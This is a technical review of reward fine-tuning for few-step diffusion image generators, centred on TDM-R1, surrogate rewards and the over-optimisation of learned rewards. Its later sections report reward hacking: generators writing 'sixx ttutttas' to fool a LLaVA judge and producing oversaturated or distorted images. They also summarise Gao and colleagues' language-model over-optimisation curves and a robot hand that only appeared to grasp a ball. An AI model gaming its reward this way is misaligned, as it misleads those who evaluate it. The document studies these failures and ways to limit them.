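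The gains came mostly from the early steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training only at noise levels 750 to 950 out of 1,000 gave almost the same GenEval score as training at all levels. Training only at levels 0 to 200 lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.40. A step-level reward is therefore most useful in the early steps, where a preference model for finished pictures is least reliable.

LPO does not suit a fast deterministic generator because it needs fresh noise to produce its candidates. Its reward model is also trained on finished pictures with noise added, and a sampler that starts from one of these noisy latents may produce a picture quite different from the original.

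### One path, one picture

TDM-R1 builds on trajectory distribution matching (TDM), a distillation method for deterministic few-step generators. In *Learning Few-Step Diffusion Models by Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2025), the generator starts from one noise sample and produces a few latents in sequence without adding fresh noise. Each training step picks one of these latents, adds noise to it and compares the teacher with the fake model there. The generator thus learns to match the teacher's distribution at every latent, including the final one. With four evenly spaced steps, the latents are at noise levels 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

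A natural reward for a noisy latent is the average score of the pictures that the sampler can still make from it:

$$r(x_t, c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid x_t)}\big[r(x, c)\big].$$

If the later steps add noise, one finished picture gives only a rough estimate of this average. Suppose a sampler spells a word correctly in 60% of the pictures it makes from latent A and 40% of those from latent B, and the reward is 1 for a correct spelling and 0 otherwise. With one picture from each, A scores higher only 36% of the time, B scores higher 16% of the time, and they tie the other 48%.

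On a deterministic path, each latent leads to exactly one picture. Because the average covers only that picture, its score is the exact reward of every latent on the path. Luo and colleagues can therefore score one picture and use the result to label all four steps.

Jia and colleagues list the lack of randomness among the obstacles to training two-step generators, while Luo and colleagues treat it as an advantage. Both can be right because they consider different uses of randomness. A policy-gradient method estimates how a step affects the score by varying that step at random, so it needs noise at that step and a probability for the outcome. Noise at later steps only makes the score less informative about the earlier step. TDM-R1 does not vary individual steps. Its images differ because they start from different noise, and the surrogate's gradient gives the direction in which to change each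 latent, so the method needs no step probabilities.

MixGRPO, a method for slow models, uses noise in only part of the path. Luo and colleagues credit its good results to the less noisy scores that this produces. In Lin and colleagues' four-step experiments, the policy-gradient method needs a random sampler, while all the other methods train with a deterministic one.

Even an exact score for a latent does not identify which call caused a failure. If the last call misspells a word, all the latents before it receive the same low score, even if they were as good as those on successful paths. The surrogate has to learn from many paths which features of an early latent tend to lead to a good picture.

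The exact score also applies only to one latent and one set of weights. Where the generator's output changes sharply with the latent, a neighbouring latent may produce a clearly different picture, and the same latent may also do so after the next weight update. If the later steps are random, the reward averaged over them usually changes more smoothly from one latent to the next. Determinism removes the error in each label, but it can make the function the surrogate has to learn more irregular.

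### A diffusion model as the reward

LaSRO's surrogate is half a diffusion network with a small head that outputs a number. TDM-R1 uses a complete diffusion model, with weights $\phi$, and takes the reward from how probable this model finds a latent compared with a reference model. The formula is the one behind DPO, in which the reward equals a log-probability ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For a latent $x_k$ at noise level $t_k$, with $x_{k:T}$ for the part of the path from pure noise down to $x_k$, it reads

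$$R_\phi(x_k, c) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\phi(x_{k:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{k:T} \mid c)}\right] + \beta \log Z(c).$$

The expectation is over noisier versions of $x_k$, which the trainer makes by adding noise. As in Diffusion-DPO, the log-probability of the path splits into single steps, and each step becomes a prediction error. The trainer noises $x_k$ to a higher level $t$ and measures how far each model misses the correct step back towards $x_k$. If $e_\phi$ and $e_{\text{ref}}$ are these errors, then

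$$R_\phi(x_k, c) = B_k\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[e_{\text{ref}}(x_k, t) - e_\phi(x_k, t)\big] + \beta\log Z(c),$$

where $B_k$ combines $\beta$ with the number of noise levels above $t_k$. A latent has a high reward if the trained model finds its way back to it better than the reference does. When the two models are identical, all latents for a prompt have the same reward.

Training adjusts $\phi$ until this reward agrees with the scores. For each prompt, Luo and colleagues generate 24 pictures and compute their group advantages $A_i$. They then train the surrogate with the group loss of DGPO, which an overlapping team had developed for slow models. It favours the latents that led to above-average pictures and weights each latent by the size of its advantage:

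$$L_{\text{surr}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_i A_i\, R_\phi(x_k^{(i)}, c)\Big).$$

As in DGPO, $Z(c)$ cancels. In practice, the trainer minimises an upper bound on this loss that needs only one random noise level at a time.

Suppose three of four pictures pass a check and one fails. Their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the failure has as much weight as the three successes together. If the surrogate gives all four latents the same reward, the advantage-weighted sum of the rewards is zero and the loss is 0.69. If it gives 0.5 to each success and −0.5 to the failure, the sum is 1.73 and the loss is 0.16.

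Luo, Hu and Tang argue in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* that GRPO succeeds because it uses detailed comparisons within a group, and that the policy gradient is not essential. Their group loss, unlike LaSRO's ranking loss, uses every picture whose score differs from the mean.

The reference model is a moving average of the surrogate's own weights. Luo and colleagues found that a frozen reference limited the surrogate, while an occasional copy of the current surrogate might be taken just after it had overfitted to noise at one step. A moving average avoids both problems, but it makes the reward ratio reflect what the surrogate has learned recently rather than everything it has learned since the start. If the surrogate's weights stopped changing, the average would catch up with them and all differences in reward would disappear. The loss would then push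 the surrogate's weights away from the average again, as long as the pictures in a group still had different scores.

### Training the generator

The generator maximises the surrogate reward at every stop on its path, minus a KL penalty:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{k,t}\Big[-R_\phi(x_k, c) + \beta_g\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta,k}(x_t \mid c)\,\|\,p_T(x_t \mid c)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_{\theta,k}(x_t \mid c)$ is the distribution of the generator's latents at stop $k$ after noising to level $t$, and $p_T$ is the slow teacher's distribution at that level. In DPOK and Flow-GRPO, the penalty compares the new and original models step by step along each path. TDM-R1 compares only the overall distributions, so a given starting noise can lead to a completely different picture without penalty, as long as the pictures as a whole still resemble the teacher's. Luo and colleagues think the step-by-step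 constraint is stricter than necessary.

To save memory, they do not backpropagate through the surrogate, and they found that this makes no difference to performance. What remains of the reward gradient is the difference between the predictions of the surrogate and its reference. In terms of velocities, the gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(a_t\,(v_\phi - v_{\text{ref}}) + b_t\,(v_T - v_{\text{fake}})\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial x_k}{\partial \theta}\right],$$

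where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are positive weights and all four networks look at the same noised latent. (The published formula has the opposite sign on the teacher's part, which would drive the generator away from the teacher and is probably a slip.) The two parts have the same form. In the reward part, the surrogate plays the role of the teacher and its moving average that of the fake model.

This form also explains why the pictures stay sharp even though the surrogate learns from denoising errors. Using the DGPO loss directly on a few-step generator pulls its output towards a blurred average. The surrogate, however, is an ordinary diffusion model, which should predict an average. When the trainer subtracts one average prediction from another, the blur they share cancels, and the generator receives only the difference that the rewards produced.

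One round of training proceeds as follows:

1. Generate 24 pictures for a prompt in four deterministic steps and keep the latents at every stop.
2. Score the finished pictures, compute their advantages and give each latent the advantage of the picture it led to.
3. Update the surrogate on the latents.
4. Update the fake model on noised samples from the generator.
5. Update the generator with the combined gradient, setting $\beta_g$ so that the reward part is twice as large as the penalty part.

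The final latent is one of the stops, so the last call receives its own reward gradient, which a policy gradient cannot provide. But training requires four networks besides the generator: a surrogate, its moving average, a teacher and a fake model. Luo and colleagues train only LoRA matrices, so these networks could share most of their weights, but each still has to run.

### Results at four calls

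Luo and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into a four-step TDM generator and fine-tuned it separately on two non-differentiable rewards, GenEval and the text-rendering reward that Flow-GRPO used. They measured the remaining scores in the table on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, and used none of those scores in training. The slow models need 80 calls because they take 40 steps and guidance requires two calls per step.

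| Model | Calls | GenEval | Text | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| TDM, before fine-tuning | 4 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 4.05 | 0.99 | 22.36 |
| TDM-R1, trained on GenEval | 4 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 1.11 | 22.39 |
| TDM-R1, trained on text | 4 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 4.11 | 1.09 | 22.62 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on GenEval | 80 | 0.95 | – | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
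| DGPO, trained on GenEval | 80 | 0.97 | – | 4.03 | 1.08 | 22.41 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on text | 80 | – | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| DGPO, trained on text | 80 | – | 0.96 | 4.09 | 1.02 | 22.52 |

Fine-tuning raised the four-call generator's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.92 and its text accuracy from 0.55 to 0.95, both far above the original 80-call model's results. Slow models that were also fine-tuned with rewards scored higher on GenEval, at 0.95 and 0.97. On text accuracy, the four-call generator beat Flow-GRPO and came within 0.01 of DGPO.

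Within GenEval, the largest gain was in object position, from 0.23 to 0.93. Counting rose from 0.49 to 0.88, and assigning the right colour to each of two objects rose from 0.44 to 0.91. Flow-GRPO scores higher on position (0.99) and counting (0.95), but lower on assigning colours (0.86).

None of the held-out scores fell after training on GenEval. DeQA, PickScore and a separate aesthetic score hardly changed, while ImageReward rose by 0.12 and UnifiedReward, another learned judge, rose from 3.30 to 3.55. ImageReward and UnifiedReward also reflect how well a picture follows its prompt, so part of their gain may come from the same improvement that GenEval measures. The results indicate that training raised the GenEval score without reducing visible quality, whereas the slow model's aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25 with Flow-GRPO.

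Training on the GenEval reward also raised text accuracy by 0.04, and training on the text reward raised the GenEval score by 0.06. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that training on one well-chosen task could improve instruction-following in general. These gains are small compared with those on the trained tasks, and four-step distillation had already lowered the generator's text accuracy by 0.04.

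The team also trained with ImageReward and HPS without using their gradients, and both scores rose. For a larger test, they applied the method to Z-Image, a model with 6 billion parameters, using HPSv3 as the reward.

| Model | Calls | HPSv3 | GenEval | Text | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 100 | 7.32 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 19.98 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, trained with DMDR | 4 | 9.13 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 20.28 |
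| Z-Image with TDM-R1 | 4 | 9.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 20.45 |

TDM-R1 leads on every measure, including those it was not trained on. It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the reward, because the comparison doesn't include a TDM version of Z-Image without reward fine-tuning. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, distillation alone raised ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.99.

### Ablations

Luo and colleagues compared TDM-R1 with several simpler or different versions, and show the results as training curves.

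Adding the DGPO loss directly to TDM's distillation loss, with no surrogate, gave modest gains early in training, but the images were blurry and performance later declined. This supports the case against applying the denoising loss directly to the generator.

With a frozen surrogate taken from a finished DGPO run, the reward rose more slowly and ended lower than with a surrogate that kept learning. The frozen surrogate was trained on a slow model's images and may score a fast model's images poorly. It also can't adapt to the generator's current mistakes. Jia and colleagues saw the same benefit from updating LaSRO's surrogate. Replacing the moving-average reference with a fixed one also reduced performance and made training less stable.

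With random paths, training was slower and ended at a lower reward. Luo and colleagues attribute this to noisier scores for the intermediate latents. But TDM distils the generator for deterministic paths, so the generator may also be worse at handling latents produced with fresh noise. Deterministic paths suit this generator better, but the experiment does not establish how much of the advantage comes from exact scores.

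The most practical alternative is to fine-tune the slow model first and distil it afterwards. TDM distillation from a DGPO model improved quickly but soon levelled off, and TDM-R1 overtook it. Luo and colleagues say this is because the teacher limits the student. But the DGPO models in their results score 0.97 on GenEval and 0.96 on text, higher than TDM-R1. If the teacher was as good as those models, its limits can't be the whole reason. Distillation must then have lost some of the teacher's ability, and continued training on the reward would help to recover it.

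The surrogate is a full diffusion model, so it can also generate pictures. With 80 calls it scored 0.89 on GenEval and 0.92 on text, lower than the four-call generator it had trained, which scored 0.92 and 0.95. Luo and colleagues point to a similar finding for language models trained with DPO, where a model that evaluates text better does not necessarily generate better text. In TDM-R1 the surrogate only needs to distinguish good latents from bad ones, and the generator also benefits from the teacher, which pulls it towards clean pictures.

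### Exact scores, learned errors and fewer calls

The labels on a deterministic path may be exact, but the generator follows the surrogate, which is only fitted to those labels. *Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching* (Xiu and Li, 2026) points out that the generator can therefore exploit the surrogate's errors. In TDM-R1, the final generator call depends especially on the fit, because the target reward reaches it only through the surrogate. Regularly updating the surrogate limits this exploitation, since patterns it overrates soon appear in images with low scores. The held-out scores on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium show no sign of serious exploitation.

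*DualHeads* (Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the learned reward but drops the teacher and the fake model. It attaches two small classifiers to one frozen diffusion network. The reward classifier learns from finished pictures with noise added, each labelled between 0 and 1 according to the group advantage. The other classifier learns to distinguish reference pictures from the generator's, and its output replaces the KL penalty. The generator follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the two outputs, and the ratio of the weights sets the strength of the penalty.

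The reward classifier does not use exact scores. The same noisy latent could lead to many finished pictures, so the classifier can at best learn the average of their labels. Even so, a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.90 on GenEval and 0.92 on text, close to TDM-R1's 0.92 and 0.95. The two methods differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a learned reward can evidently work well without exact scores at the intermediate steps.

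It is unclear how well TDM-R1 would work with fewer than four calls. In their conference abstract, Luo and colleagues describe it as a method for "one- and few-step" models with 0.6 to 6 billion parameters, but the results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image are all for four calls. With two calls, the path has one intermediate latent, and the jump from it to the finished picture is longer and probably steeper, so the surrogate would have a harder function to learn. With one call, there is no intermediate latent, so TDM-R1 would lose the benefit of step-level scores and become a regularly updated surrogate for finished latents, combined with distribution matching. Its objective allows this, and LaSRO shows that a surrogate can train a one-step generator, but the four-call results don't establish that TDM-R1 would also succeed with one call.

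## Reward over-optimisation and how it is limited

A generator can exploit errors in its reward to score higher without making better pictures. Training on a surrogate adds the surrogate's errors to those of the target reward. Over-optimisation then depends on three quantities: how good people would judge a picture to be, $h(x,c)$; the target reward $r(x,c)$, which is a proxy for that judgement; and the surrogate's score $R_\psi(x,c)$, which approximates $r$. The target gap is the mismatch between $h$ and $r$, and the surrogate gap is the mismatch between $r$ and $R_\psi$. Policy gradients and weighted denoising losses use the target's scores directly, so they are affected only by the target gap.

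An invented example shows how the two gaps add up. A generator makes shop signs that should read "OPEN", and training can change only the thickness $b$ of the letters, which starts at 0. The target reward is the average share of letters that a text-recognition program reads correctly. The surrogate learned from signs with $b$ between 0 and 1, where thicker letters always won, and it extends this trend to thicker letters still. People like moderately thick letters and find very thick ones ugly. Suppose that

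$$r = \min(0.5 + 0.5b,\; 1), \qquad R_\psi = 0.5 + 0.5b, \qquad h = 0.5 + 0.4b - 0.25b^2 .$$

| Thickness $b$ (invented) | Surrogate score | Target reward | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

People like the signs most at $b = 0.8$. The target reward keeps rising until $b = 1$, so even a method that uses the exact target scores makes the signs worse. Beyond 1 the target is flat, but the surrogate still has a slope of 0.5, so training keeps increasing $b$ until people like the signs less than they did before training.

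Definitions differ on where over-optimisation starts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as any range in which the true reward falls as the training reward rises, which here begins at $b = 0.8$. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) call a reward hackable if maximising it can make the generator worse than the original model, as happens here at $b = 2$.

### The measured curve

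Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how over-optimisation develops in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

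The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance between the optimised and the original model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the original model scores 0 and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score reaches 1.36 at $d = 2.7$ and is back at zero at $d = 7.4$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

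This set-up closely resembles LaSRO's. The gold model corresponds to the target reward and the proxy to the surrogate, and both teams train on rankings without random disagreement. The curve therefore describes the surrogate gap. Gao and colleagues point out that over-optimisation also arises from a mismatch between the labels and what people want, which their experiment leaves out.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, the gold score keeps rising, by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data, where a learned rule such as "longer is better" stops being true. The thick letters in the invented example are a case of this.

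Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to language models trained with DPO and similar losses, using GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. These results suggest that the curve for image generators has a similar shape, but they don't provide its constants.

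### Exploited image rewards

In one of the clearest cases, Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with the vision-language model LLaVA as the judge. The generator began to write text that loosely resembled the number, such as "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles, and LLaVA judged the count correct. When the reward favoured images with large compressed files, the pictures eventually turned into noise with no recognisable subject. Both rewards are non-differentiable, so a generator can exploit a reward without using its gradient.

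The same team trained a model on four prompts with ImageReward and tracked a separate aesthetic score. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 scored pictures, though not severely. Spelling rewards can also be exploited. He et al. show a noisy picture of a storefront with a blurred background, generated by a Flow-GRPO model trained on text accuracy.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) compared several types of reward on the same generator, Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro produces a picture as a sequence of tokens rather than by diffusion, but developers use the same kinds of reward for both kinds of model. Training on the preference score HPS gave vivid, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less accurately, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector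 gave simple scenes built around the requested objects, while preference and image-quality scores fell. Every reward led to structural flaws, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether reward models penalise such flaws, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one flawed and one flawless picture for the same prompt. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half correct, so random scores would give 0.50.

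| Reward model | Flawless picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

DeQA, which was used to measure image quality for Flow-GRPO and TDM-R1, performed about as well as chance. A stable DeQA score is evidence that fine-tuning hasn't added noise or damaged textures, but it doesn't rule out malformed hands.

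### Loss of variety

A generator can lose variety even when the reward contains no error. The reward scores each picture separately, so without a penalty, a generator maximises its average reward by making only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt, rather than many good ones. In a one-step generator, the output would then hardly depend on the starting noise.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) adds a bonus for variety within a group of pictures. A plain bonus would change which generator is optimal, so the method rewards the change in variety from one state to the next. A theorem in the paper shows that this leaves the optimum unchanged. If so, the bonus can affect how training proceeds, but it doesn't remove the incentive to repeat one picture. The method also clips the bonus because a generator can exploit the bonus too.

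He and colleagues instead enlarge the group advantage of pictures that are good and unlike the others, without changing its sign. They tested this on a toy problem with several separate clusters of high reward. DDPO with a strong KL penalty failed to raise the reward, and with a weak penalty it lost most of the variety. Training with the modified advantage reached all the clusters, including the one the original model reached least often.

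### Staying close to the original model

The common countermeasures act on different gaps and have different costs.

| Countermeasure | Acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Both gaps | Slower training, less freedom to improve on the original |
| Distillation loss | Both gaps | Teacher pictures or extra networks |
| Refreshing the surrogate | Surrogate gap | More target scores |
| Varied prompts | Flaws specific to a few prompts | Collecting and filtering prompts |
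| Several rewards | Target gap | Slower progress on each reward |
| Early stopping | Both gaps | Needs a trustworthy metric |

A KL penalty limits how far the generator can move into regions where the reward is unreliable. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score at a given distance $d$ was the same however strong the penalty was, and the penalty only made the score level off sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

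Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, came to a similar conclusion for image generators. Runs with a penalty took longer to reach a given reward, but at that reward their images had flaws similar to those from runs without one. In Flow-GRPO's GenEval results, however, the penalty prevented a large loss of image quality at the same reward, which seems to contradict this finding.

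This is probably because GenEval has a ceiling. A generator close to the ceiling can keep changing without affecting its score, so two runs with equal scores may be at very different distances from the original model. PickScore has no such ceiling, and the penalty made less difference to quality when training on it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports held-out scores for Flow-GRPO after PickScore training. ImageReward is 1.28 with the penalty and 1.24 without it, and the aesthetic score is 5.92 with the penalty and 6.15 without it. The penalty still preserved variety in that task.

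A fixed penalty also limits real improvement, because the original model is usually worse than the one in training. In *iADD* (2026), a version with a DPOK-style penalty resisted exploitation better than the unpenalised version, but did not match it at equal reward or equal variety.

He and colleagues therefore penalise only the pictures whose reward looks suspicious. Let $w$ be the share of the batch that a picture beats on a given score. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as two other reward models, the suspicion score is

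$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \tfrac12\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big) + w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big].$$

If a picture of a sign beats 95% of the batch on spelling but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on the aesthetic score, the mean of the last two is 25%, so $U = 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$ and the picture is a candidate for the penalty. A picture that beats 95%, 85% and 75% on the same scores has $U = 0.15$ and is probably not penalised. Penalising about 10% of each batch was enough to prevent reward hacking in the experiments. The method also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator from time to time, which allows further progress but no longer limits the total distance from the original.

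The two extra models in this method are ImageReward and the aesthetic score. In more than half of the pairs that Hong and colleagues collected, the flawed picture had the higher aesthetic score. The filter may therefore catch noise and dull pictures more reliably than distorted objects.

For few-step generators, the distillation loss can replace the KL penalty. Distribution matching compares the generator's current images with the teacher's, so it directly penalises drift. LaSRO's consistency loss limits drift less directly, because it is computed on noised training images rather than on the generator's current output.

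Jia and colleagues also added this loss to RLCM and PSO, which makes the comparison with LaSRO fairer but doesn't show the effect of the loss. DMDR provides better evidence, because training on the reward without the distillation loss made prompt-following collapse. A consistency loss adds little computation if the distillation data already exist. Making the data from scratch takes a lot of computation, since each of LaSRO's 700,000 pictures took 40 steps of SDXL and another 8 steps of a refining model.

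### Refreshing the surrogate

Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate how much it helps to refresh the proxy during training. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal legs, with a new proxy for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,\big(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k\big).$$

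With the invented constants used earlier and $d = 2.7$, four legs raise the score from 1.36 to 3.24. These scores are calculated from the fitted curve, and the calculation must fail for very large $k$. In the ablations of both LaSRO and TDM-R1, at least, a surrogate works better if it keeps learning.

A ranking loss can miss some errors even with a refresh. In the shop-sign example, every sign with $b$ above 1 gets the same target score. These signs form no pairs of better and worse pictures, so the surrogate can't learn from them that thicker letters have stopped raising the score. A surrogate that predicts the scores, as in DOLLAR, could learn that the target is flat there. LaSRO's ranking loss can correct the error only if some of the new signs score lower than others.

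Each refresh also needs new target scores. With six samples per prompt, LaSRO scores twelve pictures per prompt at every generator update, six from each of two network calls. A refresh also does not close the target gap, because the surrogate would learn that LLaVA accepts "sixx ttutttas" as a count of six.

### Varied prompts and combined rewards

When training prompts are too similar, a generator can settle on a single style or layout that scores well on all of them. Jia and colleagues removed duplicates from 2.9 million prompts, leaving 1.5 million, then used a measure of text similarity to select about 873,000 that were not too close to one another. They cite earlier work for the claim that this reduces over-optimisation, but did not test it separately. Varied prompts should help against flaws tied to particular subjects, but they offer less protection against flaws such as oversaturation,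 which can raise the score for almost any prompt.

Combining rewards makes exploitation harder, since a trick that raises one score may lower another. When Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone, the images often had the right objects but simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward brought back richer scenes. Flaws were then milder and appeared later, but long training still produced them, so the team also recommends early stopping.

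The drawback of combining rewards is slower progress. After 300 rounds with three rewards, the model scored 0.92 on GenEval and 0.31 on HPSv2.1, compared with 0.98 and 0.36 for models trained on each reward separately.

Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with an object detector only partly solved the problem, because neither reward penalises structural flaws. They built an additional reward, ArtifactReward, by asking a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and using the probability that it answers "no" as the reward. An automatic search improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward reached an accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs, though this figure may be too high because the search used pictures of the same kind.

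The table shows results for the larger Janus-Pro model, with 7 billion parameters, on a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

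HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. ArtifactReward raised realism well above the original level but lost much of the aesthetic gain, probably because part of that gain had come from strong colours. The choice of rewards therefore matters more than their number, because a combination protects only against flaws that at least one of its rewards penalises.

Some changes reduce reward exploitation without adding another reward model. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the group advantage magnifies tiny score differences, and they also suggest leaving out prompts whose images all score nearly the same.

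### Stopping early, and LaSRO's FID curves

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before the images deteriorate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this does not remove the causes of reward exploitation. Early stopping also requires a way to tell when to stop. Black and colleagues judged this by eye, while Jia and colleagues combined visual checks with FID.

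Jia and colleagues optimised ImageReward aggressively with LaSRO and the competing methods, saving checkpoints every 1,000 updates up to 5,000. For each checkpoint, they plotted ImageReward against FID, which they measured by comparing two-step images for the MJHQ-30K prompts with that collection's reference images. Aggressive optimisation raised ImageReward but reduced fidelity. LaSRO's curve was consistently closer than the others to the corner of the plot with high ImageReward and low FID.

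The team's main comparison uses each method's checkpoint with the lowest FID, so the ImageReward scores it reports may not be the highest each method reached, and the methods may be compared after different amounts of training. Choosing checkpoints by FID also makes FID less useful as a held-out metric for them.

FID is a useful complement to ImageReward because it depends on the whole set of pictures. Noise, odd colours and lost variety can all raise it. But FID ignores prompts, so a generator that draws cats for dog prompts and dogs for cat prompts could still score well. Jia and colleagues add that FID needs a reference set and doesn't always agree with human judgement.

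### Held-out metrics and human ratings

A held-out metric is good evidence only if its errors differ from those of the training reward, and many preference models are too similar for that. HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score all build on CLIP. ImageReward does not, but it was trained on the same kind of human comparisons as HPSv2 and PickScore.

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) trained generators on one reward at a time and found that other rewards sometimes rose as well. It attributes this partly to correlation between the reward models, since attractive pictures score well on most of them. Over-optimisation can be easier to detect with a different kind of metric. DPO training with the aesthetic model VILA as the reward considerably lowered VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

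*Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (June 2026) selected starting noise to score well on one preference metric and counted how often the other metrics also improved over 100 prompts. Gains on HPSv2 and PickScore carried over to the other metrics more often than gains on ImageReward did. HPSv2 and PickScore may be better guides to what people like, or they may share more of their errors with the other metrics.

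A simple calculation shows why several similar metrics add little. If $m$ metrics have errors of equal variance and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, averaging the metrics leaves a fraction

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

of the variance. For four metrics this is 0.40 when $\rho = 0.2$ and 0.85 when $\rho = 0.8$. In the latter case, four scores are hardly more reliable than one. The real correlations are unknown, but they can't be complete, since DRaFT training on PickScore raised HPSv2 far less than training on HPSv2 did. TDM-R1's stable held-out scores are encouraging for the same reason, although several of them come from learned judges of this family.

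Human ratings can reveal flaws that all the automatic metrics miss. In *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, five expert evaluators scored each picture for general preference, visual appeal and match with the prompt, and rated LPO above both SPO and Diffusion-DPO on all three. LPO's lead in prompt-matching was smaller than on automatic benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the prompts in the human study, which were not especially hard to follow, so all the models did fairly well.

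Human raters need many comparisons to detect small differences. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 independent comparisons. Appearances can also mislead raters. Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A rater who sees one picture per prompt can't notice that the generator makes nearly the same picture every time, so a test for lost variety has to show several pictures for the same prompt side by side.

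## Updates without a surrogate and how the methods compare

A surrogate reward has errors, and training it takes many target scores before the generator changes. Some methods avoid these problems by using the target scores more directly. They include training on the best of several generated pictures, fine-tuning the slow model before distilling it, and using a ranking of pictures to set the direction of the update.

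### Generate, keep the best and distil

The simplest way to use a score is to filter pictures with it. The trainer generates $N$ pictures for a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the generator on it. If 30% of the pictures pass a spelling check, the best of six passes 88% of the time. If only 2% pass, the best of six passes 11% of the time, and most of the training pictures still contain misspelled text.

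For a score without ties, let $u$ be the share of the generator's pictures that a given picture beats. Keeping the best of $N$ multiplies the picture's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence from the original generator is the average logarithm of this factor over the kept pictures:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

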